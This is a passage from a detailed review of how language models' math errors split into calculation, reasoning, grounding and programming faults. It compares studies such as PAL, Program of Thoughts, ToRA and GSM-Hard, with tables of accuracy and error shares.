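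Each problem requires the same reasoning in every row, yet calculation errors rise from a quarter of the wrong answers to nearly three-quarters. The share of calculation errors therefore depends heavily on the numbers in the problems. Yang and colleagues took the original problems from GSM8K's public training set, so the models may have seen them before, which would lower the error rates in the first row.

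Reasoning errors double, which is more surprising, but some of that increase may come from the method. In a preliminary check, the second model rewrote about 90% of solutions successfully. If it fails on one calculation error in ten and the faulty formula never matches, about five points of the 19.2% for the largest numbers would be misclassified calculation errors. Correcting all three rows in this way would remove about half the increase.

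Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025), in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested the same effect with a more accurate method. They changed the numbers in 100 GSM8K problems, using values of up to 10 million in the hardest versions. GPT-4o translated each wrong solution into a Python program, and an interpreter ran it. They classified the error as "non-logical" if the program produced the right answer and "logical" if it didn't. Non-logical errors include miscopied numbers as well as miscalculations. When the researchers classified 200 solutions by hand, they agreed with 197 of the automatic labels.

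Shrestha and colleagues gave GPT-4o only a list of the numbers in the problem, which was enough for it to correct a miscopied number. When it could read the whole problem, it tended to repair faulty reasoning while translating it, which would cause logical errors to be classified as non-logical. Yang and colleagues gave their second model the full problem, so some of the errors they classified as calculation errors may really be reasoning errors. Such misclassifications would offset at least some of the failed rewrites.

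With the better method, logical errors still increased as the numbers grew for eight of the nine models that Shrestha and colleagues tested. They rose by about 4 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 14 for Gemma 2 2B between versions whose numbers had as many digits as the originals and versions with numbers in the millions. GPT-4o was the exception, with almost no change. Shrestha and colleagues suspect that large numbers are rare in the problems that models train on.

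### Solutions with several faults

A model might write that the school has 14 × 12 = 148 pencils and that the teachers keep 28, then divide 148 by 20. This solution contains a miscalculation and also leaves out the subtraction. The methods above would differ in how they treat it. *MathDebugger* (2025), a benchmark for diagnosing errors in machine-written math data, classifies such solutions by their earliest fault and excludes those with independent faults that have no clear order.

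| Study | Class of the solution | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Probably several classes | Every reason that GPT-4o lists gets a label |
| Yang and colleagues | Reasoning error | A calculation error requires a correct formula |
| Shrestha and colleagues | Logical error | A non-logical error requires a program that gives the right answer |
| *MathDebugger* | Calculation error | The earliest fault counts |
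| *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models* | Not in the main data | Each solution has one planted error |
| Chirkova and colleagues | Not in the data | Annotators skip outputs with several faults |

The two methods that redo the arithmetic measure roughly what Wei and colleagues called "calculator error only". Counting every fault can give a much larger share of calculation errors, as it did for LaMDA. The choice of what to count matters even more for reasoning models, whose failures researchers also label with model judges, because a long solution can contain many faults.

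Classing solutions that contain both kinds of error as reasoning errors can also make a weak model look good at arithmetic. With numbers up to 9,999, calculation errors made up 50% of Mistral-7B's wrong answers and between 69% and 83% of the other five models'. As Yang and colleagues point out, Mistral's lower share does not mean that it calculates well. It made so many reasoning errors that many of its miscalculations were not counted as calculation errors.

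## Letting an interpreter do the arithmetic

Shrestha and colleagues used an interpreter to redo the arithmetic in finished solutions and find out what had gone wrong. A model can also leave the arithmetic to an interpreter from the start by writing a program for it to run. *PAL* (short for "program-aided language models"; Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) compared such programs with written chains of thought on eight sets of word problems. Its main model was Codex, which Wei and colleagues had tested with an external calculator, so the two studies show how much a calculator and an interpreter each helped the same model.

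### One problem as text and as a program

The table shows two solutions to a problem that asks how much money Olivia has left if she starts with $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each. One is a program that Gao and colleagues included as an example in their prompt, and the other takes the same steps in words.

| Written solution | Program | Work that moves to the interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Olivia has 23 dollars. | `money_initial = 23` | None |
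| She buys 5 bagels | `bagels = 5` | None |
| at 3 dollars each. | `bagel_cost = 3` | None |
| They cost 5 × 3 = 15 dollars. | `money_spent = bagels * bagel_cost` | Multiplying 5 by 3 |
| She has 23 − 15 = 8 dollars left. | `money_left = money_initial - money_spent` | Carrying the 15 forward and subtracting it from 23 |

The model still copies three numbers from the problem, sets up the cost as a product and the remainder as a difference, and puts the steps in order. The program doesn't contain the numbers 15 and 8, because the interpreter calculates them.

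The model still has to choose the right operations when an interpreter does the arithmetic, as the paper's opening example of a failed chain of thought illustrates. A bakery bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and gets 6 unsold loaves back from a grocery store. The written solution calculates 200 − 132 − 6 = 62. The subtraction is correct, but the solution should have added the 6 returned loaves to get 74. An interpreter would also return 62 if the program subtracted them.

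### The gain on GSM8K

Codex solved 65.6% of the GSM8K test problems when it wrote out its steps and 72.0%, or about 84 more problems, when it wrote programs for an interpreter to run. Both figures are averages over three orderings of the examples in the prompt, and the order made little difference. The gain was between 2.7 and 7 percentage points on six easier sets of word problems.

The external calculator had raised Codex's score by only 2.3 points. This gain is hard to compare with the gain from programs because they come from different runs, and the runs differed by as much as the calculator added. Gao and colleagues got 65.6% from Codex with written steps alone, slightly more than the 65.4% that Wei and colleagues got after correcting the arithmetic. The contrast is clearer for text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, because both papers give its score with written steps as 46.9%. The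 calculator raised that to 49.6%, and programs raised it to 65.8%.

The gain of 18.9 points equals more than a third of that model's failures. In the hand counts, calculation errors made up 8% of wrong answers for LaMDA and 15% for text-davinci-003, a close relative of the model. Even if the calculator missed many equations, better arithmetic can hardly explain the whole gain. Writing programs must also have helped the model correctly set up some problems that it had got wrong in words.

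Using programs can also lower accuracy. The older model text-davinci-001 solved 26.5% of the problems with written steps but only 8.6% with programs, presumably because it could not program well enough. For text-davinci-003, programs raised accuracy by 4.5 points. *MARIO* (Liao, Luo and colleagues, 2024) lists results from several groups in which PAL raised the GSM8K score of CodeLlama 34B, an open model trained on code, from 29.6% to 53.3% but lowered ChatGPT's from 80.8% to 78.6%. The gain from programs is therefore a poor measure of how many calculation errors a model makes, because it also depends on how many errors the model makes in programming.

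### When the model has to run its own program

Codex might have done better simply because the prompt contained code, whether or not an interpreter ran it. To test this, Gao and colleagues had Codex write the same kind of program and then predict the result itself. In one of the prompt's examples, Shawn has five toys and gets two more from each parent. The example program defined each quantity, added them up, and ended with an extra line giving the answer, 9. Codex followed this pattern on new problems.

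Without the interpreter, Codex's accuracy fell to 23.2%. Another variant kept the interpreter but removed the intermediate steps, so Codex had to write a single expression such as 5 + 2 + 2. The table shows both variants alongside the main results.

| What Codex writes | What produces the final number | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | Codex | 19.7% |
| A program, then the answer | Codex | 23.2% |
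| A one-line expression | Interpreter | 47.8% |
| Steps in words, with their values | Codex | 65.6% |
| A program | Interpreter | 72.0% |

Gao and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes mainly from combining the model with the interpreter. The result does show that code in the prompt is not enough, but the drop of nearly 49 points doesn't measure the model's arithmetic alone. A chain of thought contains each intermediate value, so the model can use the 15 when it calculates 23 − 15. A program contains only names for these values, so a model predicting the output must do every operation at once, much as if it answered with no steps. A better test of arithmetic alone would have Codex write the value of each line as a comment before writing the next. The closest result in the table is for the ordinary chain of thought, which scored only 6.4 points below the programs.

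One-line expressions scored 28 points higher than direct answers, although the paper describes the two as scoring about equally low. All the arithmetic in the one-line solutions was exact, yet they scored lower than chains of thought in which Codex did the arithmetic itself. Breaking the problem into steps evidently helps the model decide what to compute, apart from any help with the arithmetic.

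### Names, definitions and values that carry over

An interpreter gives the same result whether a variable is called `money_spent` or `d`, but the name affects the model's accuracy. When Gao and colleagues replaced the names in the example programs with single letters, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.8% to 59.0%. That is lower than the 63.1% they give for written steps in the same comparison, so exact arithmetic did not make up for the loss of the names. Adding comments such as "total price of bagels" to the single-letter programs raised accuracy to 69.0%. Descriptive names and comments help the model in the same way as the words in a chain of thought.

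Programs also require more explicit definitions. A written solution can introduce a number without a source, but an interpreter stops with an error if a program uses a quantity it has not defined. This check catches only some faults. In the pencil problem, a program that defines the teachers' 28 pencils but never subtracts them will run normally and return 8.4.

Code may also help because its notation is more consistent than prose. The researchers compared 20 pairs of solutions to puzzles about coloured objects in a row. In words, Codex wrote "fifth item" for the rightmost object in one puzzle and "third item" in another, depending on how many objects there were, but in code it always wrote `objects[-1]`. It also assigned low probabilities to numbers and quantities in seven of the 20 written solutions, while it typically assigned high probabilities to its code. The sample was small and the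 puzzles were not word problems, but a fixed notation plausibly reduces errors in word problems too.

Finally, a program carries its values forward automatically. The external calculator had to find and replace old values in later equations, and it could miss some. In a program, later lines refer to a variable such as `pencils_bought`, so nothing needs replacing. The model still has to copy the numbers from the problem itself, and models sometimes miscopy long ones. On problems with numbers in the millions, Shrestha and colleagues found miscopied digits in 4 of 100 solutions by Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model.

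### Numbers of up to seven digits

About half the numbers in GSM8K are whole numbers from 0 to 8, and Codex can usually do arithmetic on numbers that small without help. Gao and colleagues therefore made a harder version of the test set, GSM-Hard, by replacing one number in each problem with a random number of up to seven digits. For example, a robe that takes 2 bolts of blue fibre in GSM8K takes 2,287,720 in GSM-Hard.

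| Method | GSM8K | GSM-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 19.7% | 5.0% |
| Chain of thought | 65.6% | 23.1% |
| Program | 72.0% | 61.2% |

The text of the paper gives slightly different figures for GSM-Hard, 20.1% for chains of thought and 61.5% for programs, but the gap is around 40 points with either set. Putting large numbers in the worked examples raised the chain-of-thought score by only half a point, so their absence from the original prompt was not the cause of the gap.

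Large numbers could lower accuracy by making the arithmetic harder or by disturbing the reasoning. To find out which, the researchers compared 25 pairs of Codex's chains of thought, one for a problem with its original number and one for the same problem with a large number. The reasoning was nearly identical in 16 pairs, so they concluded that Codex failed mainly at arithmetic.

The sample supports this only loosely. Sixteen out of 25 has a 95% interval of about 45% to 80%, and the pairs were not all failures. In one printed example, Codex correctly multiplied 200 pounds of onions by a price of $409,201. The labels are also generous. One pair marked identical is about contact lenses with a 10% discount, but Codex applied the discount only in the large-number version. In a pair marked different, Codex made a new reasoning error with the large numbers. It took $2 off each of three baskets in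 the original problem but subtracted 18 × 2 in the large-number version.

The programs' scores give another estimate of how much arithmetic contributed to the drop on GSM-Hard. Programs lost 10.8 points and chains of thought lost 42.5. The programs' loss must have other causes, because an interpreter multiplies seven-digit numbers as reliably as small ones. If those causes lowered both scores by about the same amount, arithmetic accounts for roughly 32 of the 42.5 points chains of thought lost, or three-quarters.

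### Faulty reference answers in GSM-Hard

Some of the programs' losses in accuracy came from the test itself. Changing a number in each problem changed its answer, so Gao and colleagues needed 1,319 new answers. Where a PAL program had solved the original problem, they put the new number into the program and ran it again. For the other problems, they sampled more programs until one solved the original, making up to 100 attempts. They worked out only the remaining 50 answers by hand, so PAL's own programs produced about 96% of the reference answers.

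This works if a program that gets the original answer right also uses the right method. But a program can reach the right answer by coincidence, and the risk is greater when it is the first success in many attempts. The researchers read 25 programs and found them all correct, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 13%. The same new number must also go in the right place in the program. In the paper's own example, Olivia's $23 becomes $15,687 in the problem but 15,678 in the program.

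Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Data Ability Boundary in LLMs' Math Reasoning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve problems by writing programs, then read the first 50 GSM-Hard problems that it appeared to get wrong. In 25 of them the reference answer was wrong, usually because the program that computed it still contained a number from the original version of the problem.

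Liao and colleagues describe a GSM8K problem in which the total number of Pokémon caught by three friends was changed from 339 to 780,786. The problem asks how many one of them caught. The reference answer is still 147, as in GSM8K, because the program still uses the original total. The changed problem has no sensible answer, since its equations give 347,012⅓ Pokémon.

Many other GSM-Hard problems have become impossible in the same way. In one, Farmer Brown has 3,016,226 chickens and cows with 70 legs in total. The reference answer is 6,032,417 chickens, which is twice the total number of animals and requires about minus 3 million cows. ToRA, another model that writes programs, matched this answer by accident. Its program used a wrong formula and returned −6,032,417, and the model then left out the minus sign in its stated answer.

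A model loses marks on such problems for giving a sensible answer. One problem asks how many hours Lori must work at $8 an hour to buy shoes and a belt that together cost $3,021,699. The MARIO model, which alternates between text and code, calculated 377,712.375 hours and rounded up to 377,713, on the grounds that Lori can't work a fraction of an hour. The reference answer is the unrounded figure, so the scorer marked 377,713 wrong. MARIO's 7-billion-parameter version scored 2.5 points below ToRA's on GSM8K and 6 points below on GSM-Hard. Liao and colleagues advise against using GSM-Hard until someone fixes it.

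Chen and colleagues measured the effect of such rounding. Their model scored 70.3% on GSM8K and 54.8% on GSM-Hard, but 63.3% on GSM-Hard when they graded the raw result of the calculation instead of the stated answer. They estimate that wrong reference answers could account for the remaining 7-point gap. If wrong references cause half of the remaining failures, about 18% of GSM-Hard problems have a wrong reference answer. This extrapolates from only 50 problems, but that error rate would be more than enough to explain PAL's drop from 72.0% to 61.2%.

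The flaws do not overturn the main comparison. Wrong references lower the scores of both methods, and PAL scored 61.2% while chain of thought scored 23.1% on the same references. Impossible stories favour PAL, which outputs whatever the interpreter returns, but an advantage of 8.5 points, the size Chen and colleagues measured, is far smaller than the 38-point gap between the methods.

### Large numbers in more plausible problems

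Shrestha and colleagues built a test set that avoids negative and fractional quantities, and where a problem multiplies two quantities, they enlarged only one. Of the models they tested, GPT-3.5 Turbo is the closest in age to Codex. When the numbers in the problems went from their original length to the millions, its miscalculations and copying errors rose from 0.5% to 38.6% of solutions, while its logical errors rose by about 4 percentage points. About nine-tenths of the additional failures were therefore of a kind an interpreter could remove, which supports the PAL explanation for models of that generation.

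The extra logical errors seem to be mostly slips. When the researchers sampled 48 solutions per problem from four small models, at least one solution had correct reasoning for 94% or 95% of the problems with numbers in the millions, within two percentage points of the rate for short numbers. Some calculation errors are also slips, since models often got an operation right on its own after getting it wrong in a word problem.

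Chen and colleagues also built a cleaner set by adding about 1,000 to the numbers in GSM8K problems and keeping a new problem only if several different programs agreed on its answer. A model they had trained on GSM8K programs scored 73.8% on the original problems and 70.1% on the new ones. They conclude that language models no longer have much trouble with unfamiliar numbers. But their model leaves the arithmetic to an interpreter, so the result shows only that it chose the steps about as well with the new numbers. Numbers in the thousands are also a milder test than numbers in the millions.

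Stronger models need the interpreter less on problems like these. When the problems used numbers in the millions, GPT-4o made a miscalculation or copying error in 5.2% of its solutions, and the reasoning model o3-mini made none in 100 solutions.

### Solutions made only of equations

When a model writes a program for an interpreter to run, it no longer has to do the arithmetic, but it also writes its solution differently. Chung and Toshniwal (2026) separated these effects in *Investigating Equation-Only Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K solutions with all the prose removed, then scored the model's solutions twice. The first score uses the model's own final answers. For the second, a program ignores those answers and evaluates the model's equations.

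The researchers trained the model on three kinds of equation. In one problem, Weng earns $12 an hour and babysits for 50 minutes. The numeric version of the solution is 12/60 = 0.2 and 0.2 × 50 = 10. The symbolic version begins with v0/v1 = v2, and the version with descriptive names begins with hourly_rate/minutes_per_hour = rate_per_minute. They tested the trained models on GSM8K and on GSM-Symbolic, a set of GSM8K problems with changed names and numbers.

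| Training solutions | GSM8K, model's answer | GSM8K, equations evaluated | GSM-Symbolic, model's answer | GSM-Symbolic, equations evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric equations | 67.9% | 67.6% | 63.7% | 65.7% |
| Symbolic equations | 52.5% | 58.9% | 46.7% | 57.8% |
| Equations with descriptive names | 66.4% | 60.5% | 62.5% | 64.0% |

Before any of this training, the model solved 83.2% of GSM8K with ordinary chains of thought. Chung and Toshniwal attribute a 17-point drop to removing the prose, but part of that drop comes from the training. When they trained the model on the usual GSM8K solutions, prose included, it scored 77.0%. The model trained on numeric equations scored about 9 points lower than that.

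The results for symbolic equations resemble those for PAL programs with single-letter names, and the paper concludes that meaningful names are crucial for learning the structure of a solution. The models' own answers strongly support this, with a gap of 14 points between descriptive and symbolic names on GSM8K. The evaluated equations support it less, with a gap of only 1.6 points on GSM8K but 6 points on GSM-Symbolic. With descriptive names, the model's own answers on GSM8K were 6 points more accurate than its equations, so it must sometimes have reached the right number from equations that were wrong or that the program could not evaluate.

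The numeric equations are the simplest test of arithmetic, because each one contains both the calculation and the model's value for it. Evaluating them with a program left the GSM8K score almost unchanged and added 2 points on GSM-Symbolic, so the model made few calculation errors with numbers this small. About a third of its solutions were still wrong after this, because the equations did not fit the problem.

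## Errors that remain when code does the arithmetic

About a third of the equation-only solutions were still wrong when the arithmetic was exact, and similar failures remain when models write programs. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) sorted some of these failures by hand in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*. Their method is nearly the same as PAL, which appeared at about the same time. Codex again writes the programs, which can also call SymPy, a symbolic algebra library, so the interpreter can solve equations as well as evaluate expressions.

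Programs are especially useful for calculations with many repeated steps. A model that gets each addition right 90% of the time has about a 0.5% chance of getting 50 in a row right, whereas a short loop does all 50 exactly.

### Wrong values and wrong logic

Chen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error in programs. In a value grounding error, the model assigns the wrong value to a variable. In a logic generation error, the variables have the right values but the program does the wrong computation with them. In an invented example, a company's inventories were worth $380 million in 2018 and $420 million in 2019, and the question asks for the percentage increase. A correct program divides the $40 million increase by the 2018 value and gets 10.5%. A program that sets the 2018 value to $350 million makes a value grounding error and gets 20%. A program that has both values right but divides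 the increase by the 2019 value makes a logic generation error and gets 9.5%. The interpreter runs all three programs correctly.

| Values | Formula | Result | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| `old = 380`, `new = 420` | `(new - old) / old` | 10.5% | Correct |
| `old = 420`, `new = 380` | `(new - old) / old` | −9.5% | Value grounding error |
| `old = 380`, `new = 420` | `(new - old) / new` | 9.5% | Logic generation error |

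The researchers examined 198 failures on numerical questions from TAT-QA, a set of questions about tables and text in financial reports. They found value grounding errors alone in 47%, logic errors alone in 33% and both in 15%. In the other 5%, they judged that the program's answer was right.

The format of the questions probably contributed to the grounding errors. Codex received each table as plain text, with vertical bars between cells and each row on a new line. To find a figure for 2018, it had to match the number's position in its row to the year's position in the header. GSM8K problems don't require this kind of search, so grounding errors may make up a much smaller share of the errors there. Writing code is probably not the main cause, because Chen and colleagues note that these errors are also common in chains of thought.

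Value grounding errors correspond roughly to misreadings, and logic errors to planning errors. The match is only rough because Chen and colleagues classify an error by where it appears in the program. A model that understands a table but miscopies a digit makes a value grounding error. In the pencil problem, a program could define the boxes, the pupils and the teachers' 28 pencils correctly, then add the 28 because the model misread who keeps them. That would count as a logic error, and so would leaving out the subtraction. The 47% and 33% are therefore not estimates of how often Codex misread a question or planned badly.

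### Later counts on financial questions

A more recent count gives almost the opposite result. *Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning* (2025) reviews 100 errors on FinQA, another set of questions about financial reports. It attributes 9% to retrieving the wrong facts, 7% to faulty questions or reference answers, and 84% to logic. In this system, a separate module first picks out the relevant facts, which may prevent some grounding errors. The logic class is also broad, and includes a program that calculated a signed difference where the reference answer gives the absolute difference, and results that should have been percentages.

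Some of those 84 errors may be faults in the test. In *FinanceReasoning*, Tang, E and colleagues (2025) checked 795 questions in a version of FinQA, corrected 55 answers and clarified 58 questions. The accuracy of DeepSeek-V3, an open model, rose from 61.8% to 85.4%, even though the new scoring was stricter. Changing 14% of the questions can't by itself explain a rise of 24 points, so other changes in the evaluation must have contributed. They also corrected 19 of 288 answers in a smaller set based on TAT-QA. The share of TAT-QA failures in which the program was right could therefore be higher than 5%.

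Getting the right values is even harder when a model has to find the figures itself. In *FinDeepIndicator*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked models to calculate financial indicators from data on the web, such as IBM's lowest ratio of liabilities to assets over three years. Most models gave the correct formula more than 70% of the time, but the best system got only about 40% of the final answers right. The researchers identify data collection as the main bottleneck. Data collection involves more than value grounding, because a model can search badly as well as misread what it finds.

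### Programs without names or steps

Chen and colleagues also tested which features of a program help Codex write it correctly. In one variant, they replaced the descriptive variable names with letters such as `a` and `b`. In another, Codex had to write the whole calculation as a single equation. Their datasets included SVAMP, the elementary set that Sun and colleagues also used.

| What Codex writes | GSM8K | SVAMP | FinQA |
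|---|---|---|---|
| Program with descriptive names | 71.6% | 85.2% | 64.5% |
| Program with meaningless names | 60.2% | 83.8% | 61.6% |
| One equation | 45.8% | 81.9% | 58.9% |

Gao and colleagues saw similar losses on GSM8K when they made the same two changes to PAL. The interpreter's arithmetic is equally exact in every row, so the losses must come from the work left to the model. With a single equation, the loss on SVAMP was only 3.3 points, presumably because most SVAMP problems need few steps.

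Adding prose reasoning to code can help. On MATH, GPT-4 scored 9.8 points higher with the mixture of prose and programs used in *ToRA* than with programs alone, and 19.1 points higher than with prose alone.

Chen and colleagues sorted the questions in AQuA, a multiple-choice set, by the kind of mathematics they require. Programs helped most with equations, symbolic work, combinatorics and repeated steps, but did only about as well as chains of thought on questions labelled as arithmetic.

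### Errors that code adds

A model that writes programs can also fail in ways that a model writing prose cannot. *ToRA* (2023) reports several of these kinds of failure in a hand count of 100 failures on MATH.

| Type of failure | Share |
|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning or missing conditions | 38% |
| Misread diagram | 21% |
| Unsuitable use of a tool | 10% |
| Syntax error | 9% |
| Runtime error | 9% |
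| Invented number or answer | 5% |
| Correct answer marked wrong | 5% |
| Wrong reasoning on a problem that does not fit a program | 3% |

The table has no class for calculation errors. The three classes for tools and programming add up to 28%, with a 95% interval of about 20% to 37%. These classes only count errors that remained after the models had seen the error messages and tried again, so the models must have made more programming errors than the table shows.

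A syntax error breaks the rules of the programming language, so the program cannot run. One failure in this class began with a reused variable name, which is not itself a syntax error. The problem gave the code for a graph of a function h and asked for the sum of the integers from 0 to 8 at which h(x) is greater than x. The model took the correct formula for h from the code, but it used the name `x` for both the algebraic symbol and the integers it was testing, so Python could not evaluate the comparison and stopped. Renaming one variable would have produced the correct answer, 26. The model instead described h as a parabola, which it is not, and wrote two more programs, both with syntax errors. When it reached its limit of attempts, the scorer recorded the last error message as the model's answer.

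**Wrong library calls.** A valid Python program can still fail because it uses a library for something the library can't do. In one MATH problem, the solver must find positive integers m and n such that √(23 + √28) + √(23 − √28) = √(m + √n). The model passed this single equation with two unknowns to SymPy, and the program failed when it tried to select the positive integer solutions. The model then did the algebra in prose and made the kind of calculation error that code was supposed to prevent, answering (49, 72) instead of (46, 2004).

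Math libraries also fail to solve some equations. In an example from *Distilling Tool Knowledge into Language Models via Back-Translated Traces* (2025), SymPy could not find an exact real root of 9x³ − 20x = 8√2, and the model had no other way to continue. The model could have substituted x = t√2, an idea the library did not supply, to get 9t³ − 10t − 4 = 0, which has the simple root t = −2/3.

A program can test every possibility only when there are few enough to check in the time allowed. A computer can list all 65,536 ways to choose up or right 16 times almost at once, but with 40 choices there are over a trillion. In *ToRA*, direct searches were often infeasible in intermediate algebra and precalculus, where programs ran out of time and the model had to find a mathematical argument instead.

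**Rounding and units.** An exact calculation can still produce a number that must be converted before it answers the question. One program in *Program of Thoughts Prompting* calculates that two trains meet after 2.05 hours. If they leave at 11:00, they meet at 13:03, but a model that reads 2.05 as two hours and five minutes will answer 13:05. For such questions, Chen and colleagues had Codex convert the program's result in a further written step. Decimals can also cause errors inside a program. Python stores most of them approximately, so a test of whether 0.1 + 0.2 equals 0.3 fails.

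When a program stops with an error, the model can at least try to correct it. *Draw2Think* (2026) reports that about 95% of its models' calls to a geometry program succeeded. About 35% of the failed calls referred to an object that did not exist, such as a segment between two points that the model had drawn but never joined. The models still answered many of the problems correctly after a call failed.

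### Programs that run and still mislead

Errors are harder to notice when the program runs normally. *AdaTIR* (Fang and Sun, 2026) gives an example from the AIME competition. The problem asks for the number of 16-step paths across an 8 × 8 grid, from the lower left corner to the upper right, that change direction exactly four times. A model's program listed every sequence of 16 moves and counted 2,730 with four changes of direction. It never checked that a path had eight moves right and eight moves up, so most of the sequences it counted don't end at the upper right corner. The correct answer is 294, but the model wrote that 2,730 matched the known answer.

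Fang and Sun sorted the failures of small Qwen2.5 models that could call a code interpreter. They attributed 57.7% of their baseline model's failures on AIME to "tool-induced noise", in which an unexpected result distracts the model, and 34.2% to faulty reasoning. In the remaining 8.1%, the model should have used the interpreter but didn't. They left out problems that both the baseline and their improved model failed, so the hardest problems are probably underrepresented.

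The largest of these classes seems to include some ordinary misreadings. In the printed example, the model had to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the two numbers read across added up to 999 and the three read downwards added up to 99. The model treated each downward number as the sum of the digits in its column. Six digits add up to at most 54, so its programs found no solutions and it answered 0, even though the problem statement included a valid grid. The interpreter's output was correct for the misread problem, though Fang and Sun describe the model as distracted by the tool.

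A model may also fail to call the interpreter when code would help. In another AIME problem, two players take turns removing one or four tokens from a stack, and whoever takes the last token wins. The task is to count the stack sizes up to 2,024 for which the second player can force a win. The model worked out small cases by hand, got the stack of three wrong, extended the wrong pattern and answered 1,620 instead of 809. A short program could have checked every stack size.

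A well-trained small model can solve GSM8K problems with almost no use of a code interpreter. Fang and Sun trained a 7-billion-parameter model to avoid unnecessary interpreter calls. The average number of calls per problem fell from 0.83 to 0.02, while accuracy rose from 91.0% to 92.8%.

A model can still answer wrongly if it rejects a correct result from its code. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that asks for the squared distance from the origin to the nearest point of the curve y = x²/2 − 9. The program returned the correct value, 17, but the model kept the 18 from its own reasoning. According to a model judge, such rejections made up at least 15% of the errors for each of four models on each of four problem sets.

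Xu and colleagues reduced these errors using the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its code. They inserted an instruction to trust the result when the probabilities were high and to reconsider it when the probabilities were low. Average accuracy rose by 4.1 to 7.5 points, depending on the model. A model can therefore lose several points because of how it uses a program's output, even if its mathematical ability is unchanged.

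### Calculation and planning in Countdown

Countdown separates calculation from planning more cleanly than word problems do. The solver gets three or four numbers and must combine them, using each exactly once, to reach a target. For example, 99, 11, 46 and 48 make 44 as (99 − 11) ÷ (48 − 46). The solver has almost nothing to misread, and a program can check any answer.

In *Learning to Use Tools*, Xu and Wang (2026) first examined a model they had trained on worked examples without a calculator. They counted a calculation error if any step in its written work was wrong and a planning error if its final expression missed the target, so one response could contain both. Calculation errors were frequent with both three and four numbers, while planning errors were much more common with four than with three.

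The number of calculation errors is weak evidence of why the model failed. A Countdown solution may contain dozens of trial sums, many of which have no effect on the answer. In one failed attempt to reach 44, the model wrote −5 + 11 = −4 while trying a combination that could not have worked anyway. As with LaMDA's failures on GSM8K, counting such errors overstates how many wrong answers a calculator would fix.

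Xu and Wang then gave the model a calculator that it could call while writing. They also trained it with reinforcement learning, which has the model attempt each problem several times and makes the successful attempts more likely. The table gives results on 1,024 new problems. RLOO and DAPO are two algorithms for this training. The last column counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded.

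| Training | Calculator | One attempt | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | Yes | 35.8% | 73.7% |
| RLOO, 100 steps | No | 50.6% | 66.6% |
| RLOO, 100 steps | Yes | 56.6% | 74.0% |
| RLOO, 200 steps | Yes | 60.7% | 76.5% |
| DAPO, 100 steps | Yes | 66.0% | 76.6% |

Xu and Wang estimate that the calculator adds roughly 10 points. For RLOO, that figure compares 200 training steps with a calculator to 100 without one. With equal training, the gain on a single attempt is 6 points. Trained on worked examples alone, the calculator version scored 35.8% and the original 26.4%, but the training data also differed. Where an original example contained an error, the researchers replaced the rest of it with a correct continuation or an exact solver's answer. These corrections may account for some of the 9-point gain.

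They did not sort the errors again after adding the calculator, but the accuracy figures suggest which errors remained. Compared with the worked examples, DAPO raised accuracy on a single attempt by 30 points, but raised the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts by only 3. Most of the improvement was therefore on problems that the model could already solve some of the time, where its failures were slips. It failed all 16 attempts on about 23% of the problems, even though it could check any expression it tried with the calculator. In most of these cases it probably never found the right combination, which is a planning failure.

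Xu and Wang's own example also suggests a problem with planning. On the problem with target 44, the model trained with RLOO produced no correct solutions in 16 attempts when trained without the calculator, and four when trained with it. In the successful solution they print, the model found 48 − 46 = 2, 99 − 11 = 88 and 88 ÷ 2 = 44 unaided, and called the calculator only to confirm the result. In the failed one, the model submitted an expression it had already calculated to be 86, which a calculator would not have prevented.

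### The same models with and without an interpreter

Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, compared seven models with and without a code interpreter on 1,000 competition problems where code helps but does not replace the reasoning. Average accuracy rose from 37.8% to 43.3% with the interpreter. OpenAI's o4-mini gained the most, rising from 45.1% to 64.4%, while GPT-4.1 mini fell from 30.0% to 28.7%.

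GPT-5 then judged the errors in the solutions that had correct final answers. With the interpreter, mistakes in arithmetic and algebra became less frequent, but logical errors, unsupported assumptions and invalid strategies became more frequent in nearly all the models. The result therefore describes how models justify right answers, and does not show what share of their wrong answers each kind of error accounts for.

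A typical fault was to find a minimum by trying many values and present the result as proved. This does no harm when only the number counts, but it would be a serious error in a proof. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues read 70 solutions that scored as high-risk on their measures and found that 38 substituted computation for argument in this way. The effect varied by model. The judge preferred the solutions written with the interpreter for o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, which gained the most accuracy from it, though only narrowly for o4-mini.

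Most errors can still be calculation errors when recent models answer without such help. In *EngTrace* (2025), three experts read 137 wrong answers that four models gave to engineering problems at their default settings, presumably without an interpreter. The experts checked for conceptual errors first and used the calculation label only if no earlier category applied. Even so, most of the wrong answers from GPT-5.4 mini, Gemma 4 26B and Claude Sonnet 5 got that label. Supplying the equations helped only the fourth model, gpt-oss-20b, which had made the most conceptual errors. This is good evidence that the labels reflect real differences between the models.

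### What code changes for each class

The table combines these results with the earlier ones from PAL and MATH. Because the studies used different models and problems, the table shows only the direction of each effect, not its size.

| Effect of code | Errors | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | Numerical calculation errors; failures to carry a value forward | The model must write the right expression, run it and accept the result |
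| Reduced | Errors in algebra and counting | A library can solve equations and a loop can count, if the model sets them up correctly |
| Reduced | Errors in copying the final answer | The program prints the result, but the model may still change or reject it |
| Mostly unchanged | Misreading and value grounding errors | The interpreter accepts any number that the model enters |
| Mostly unchanged | Missing-step and planning errors | An incomplete or unsuitable program can run normally, though a search sometimes replaces a difficult argument |
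| Newly created | Syntax and runtime errors; wrong library calls; searches that never finish | The model must write a program that works as well as a correct solution |
| Newly created | Results in the wrong form; numerical checks in place of an argument | The model must interpret the output and judge what it establishes |

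## Errors of models trained to reason at length

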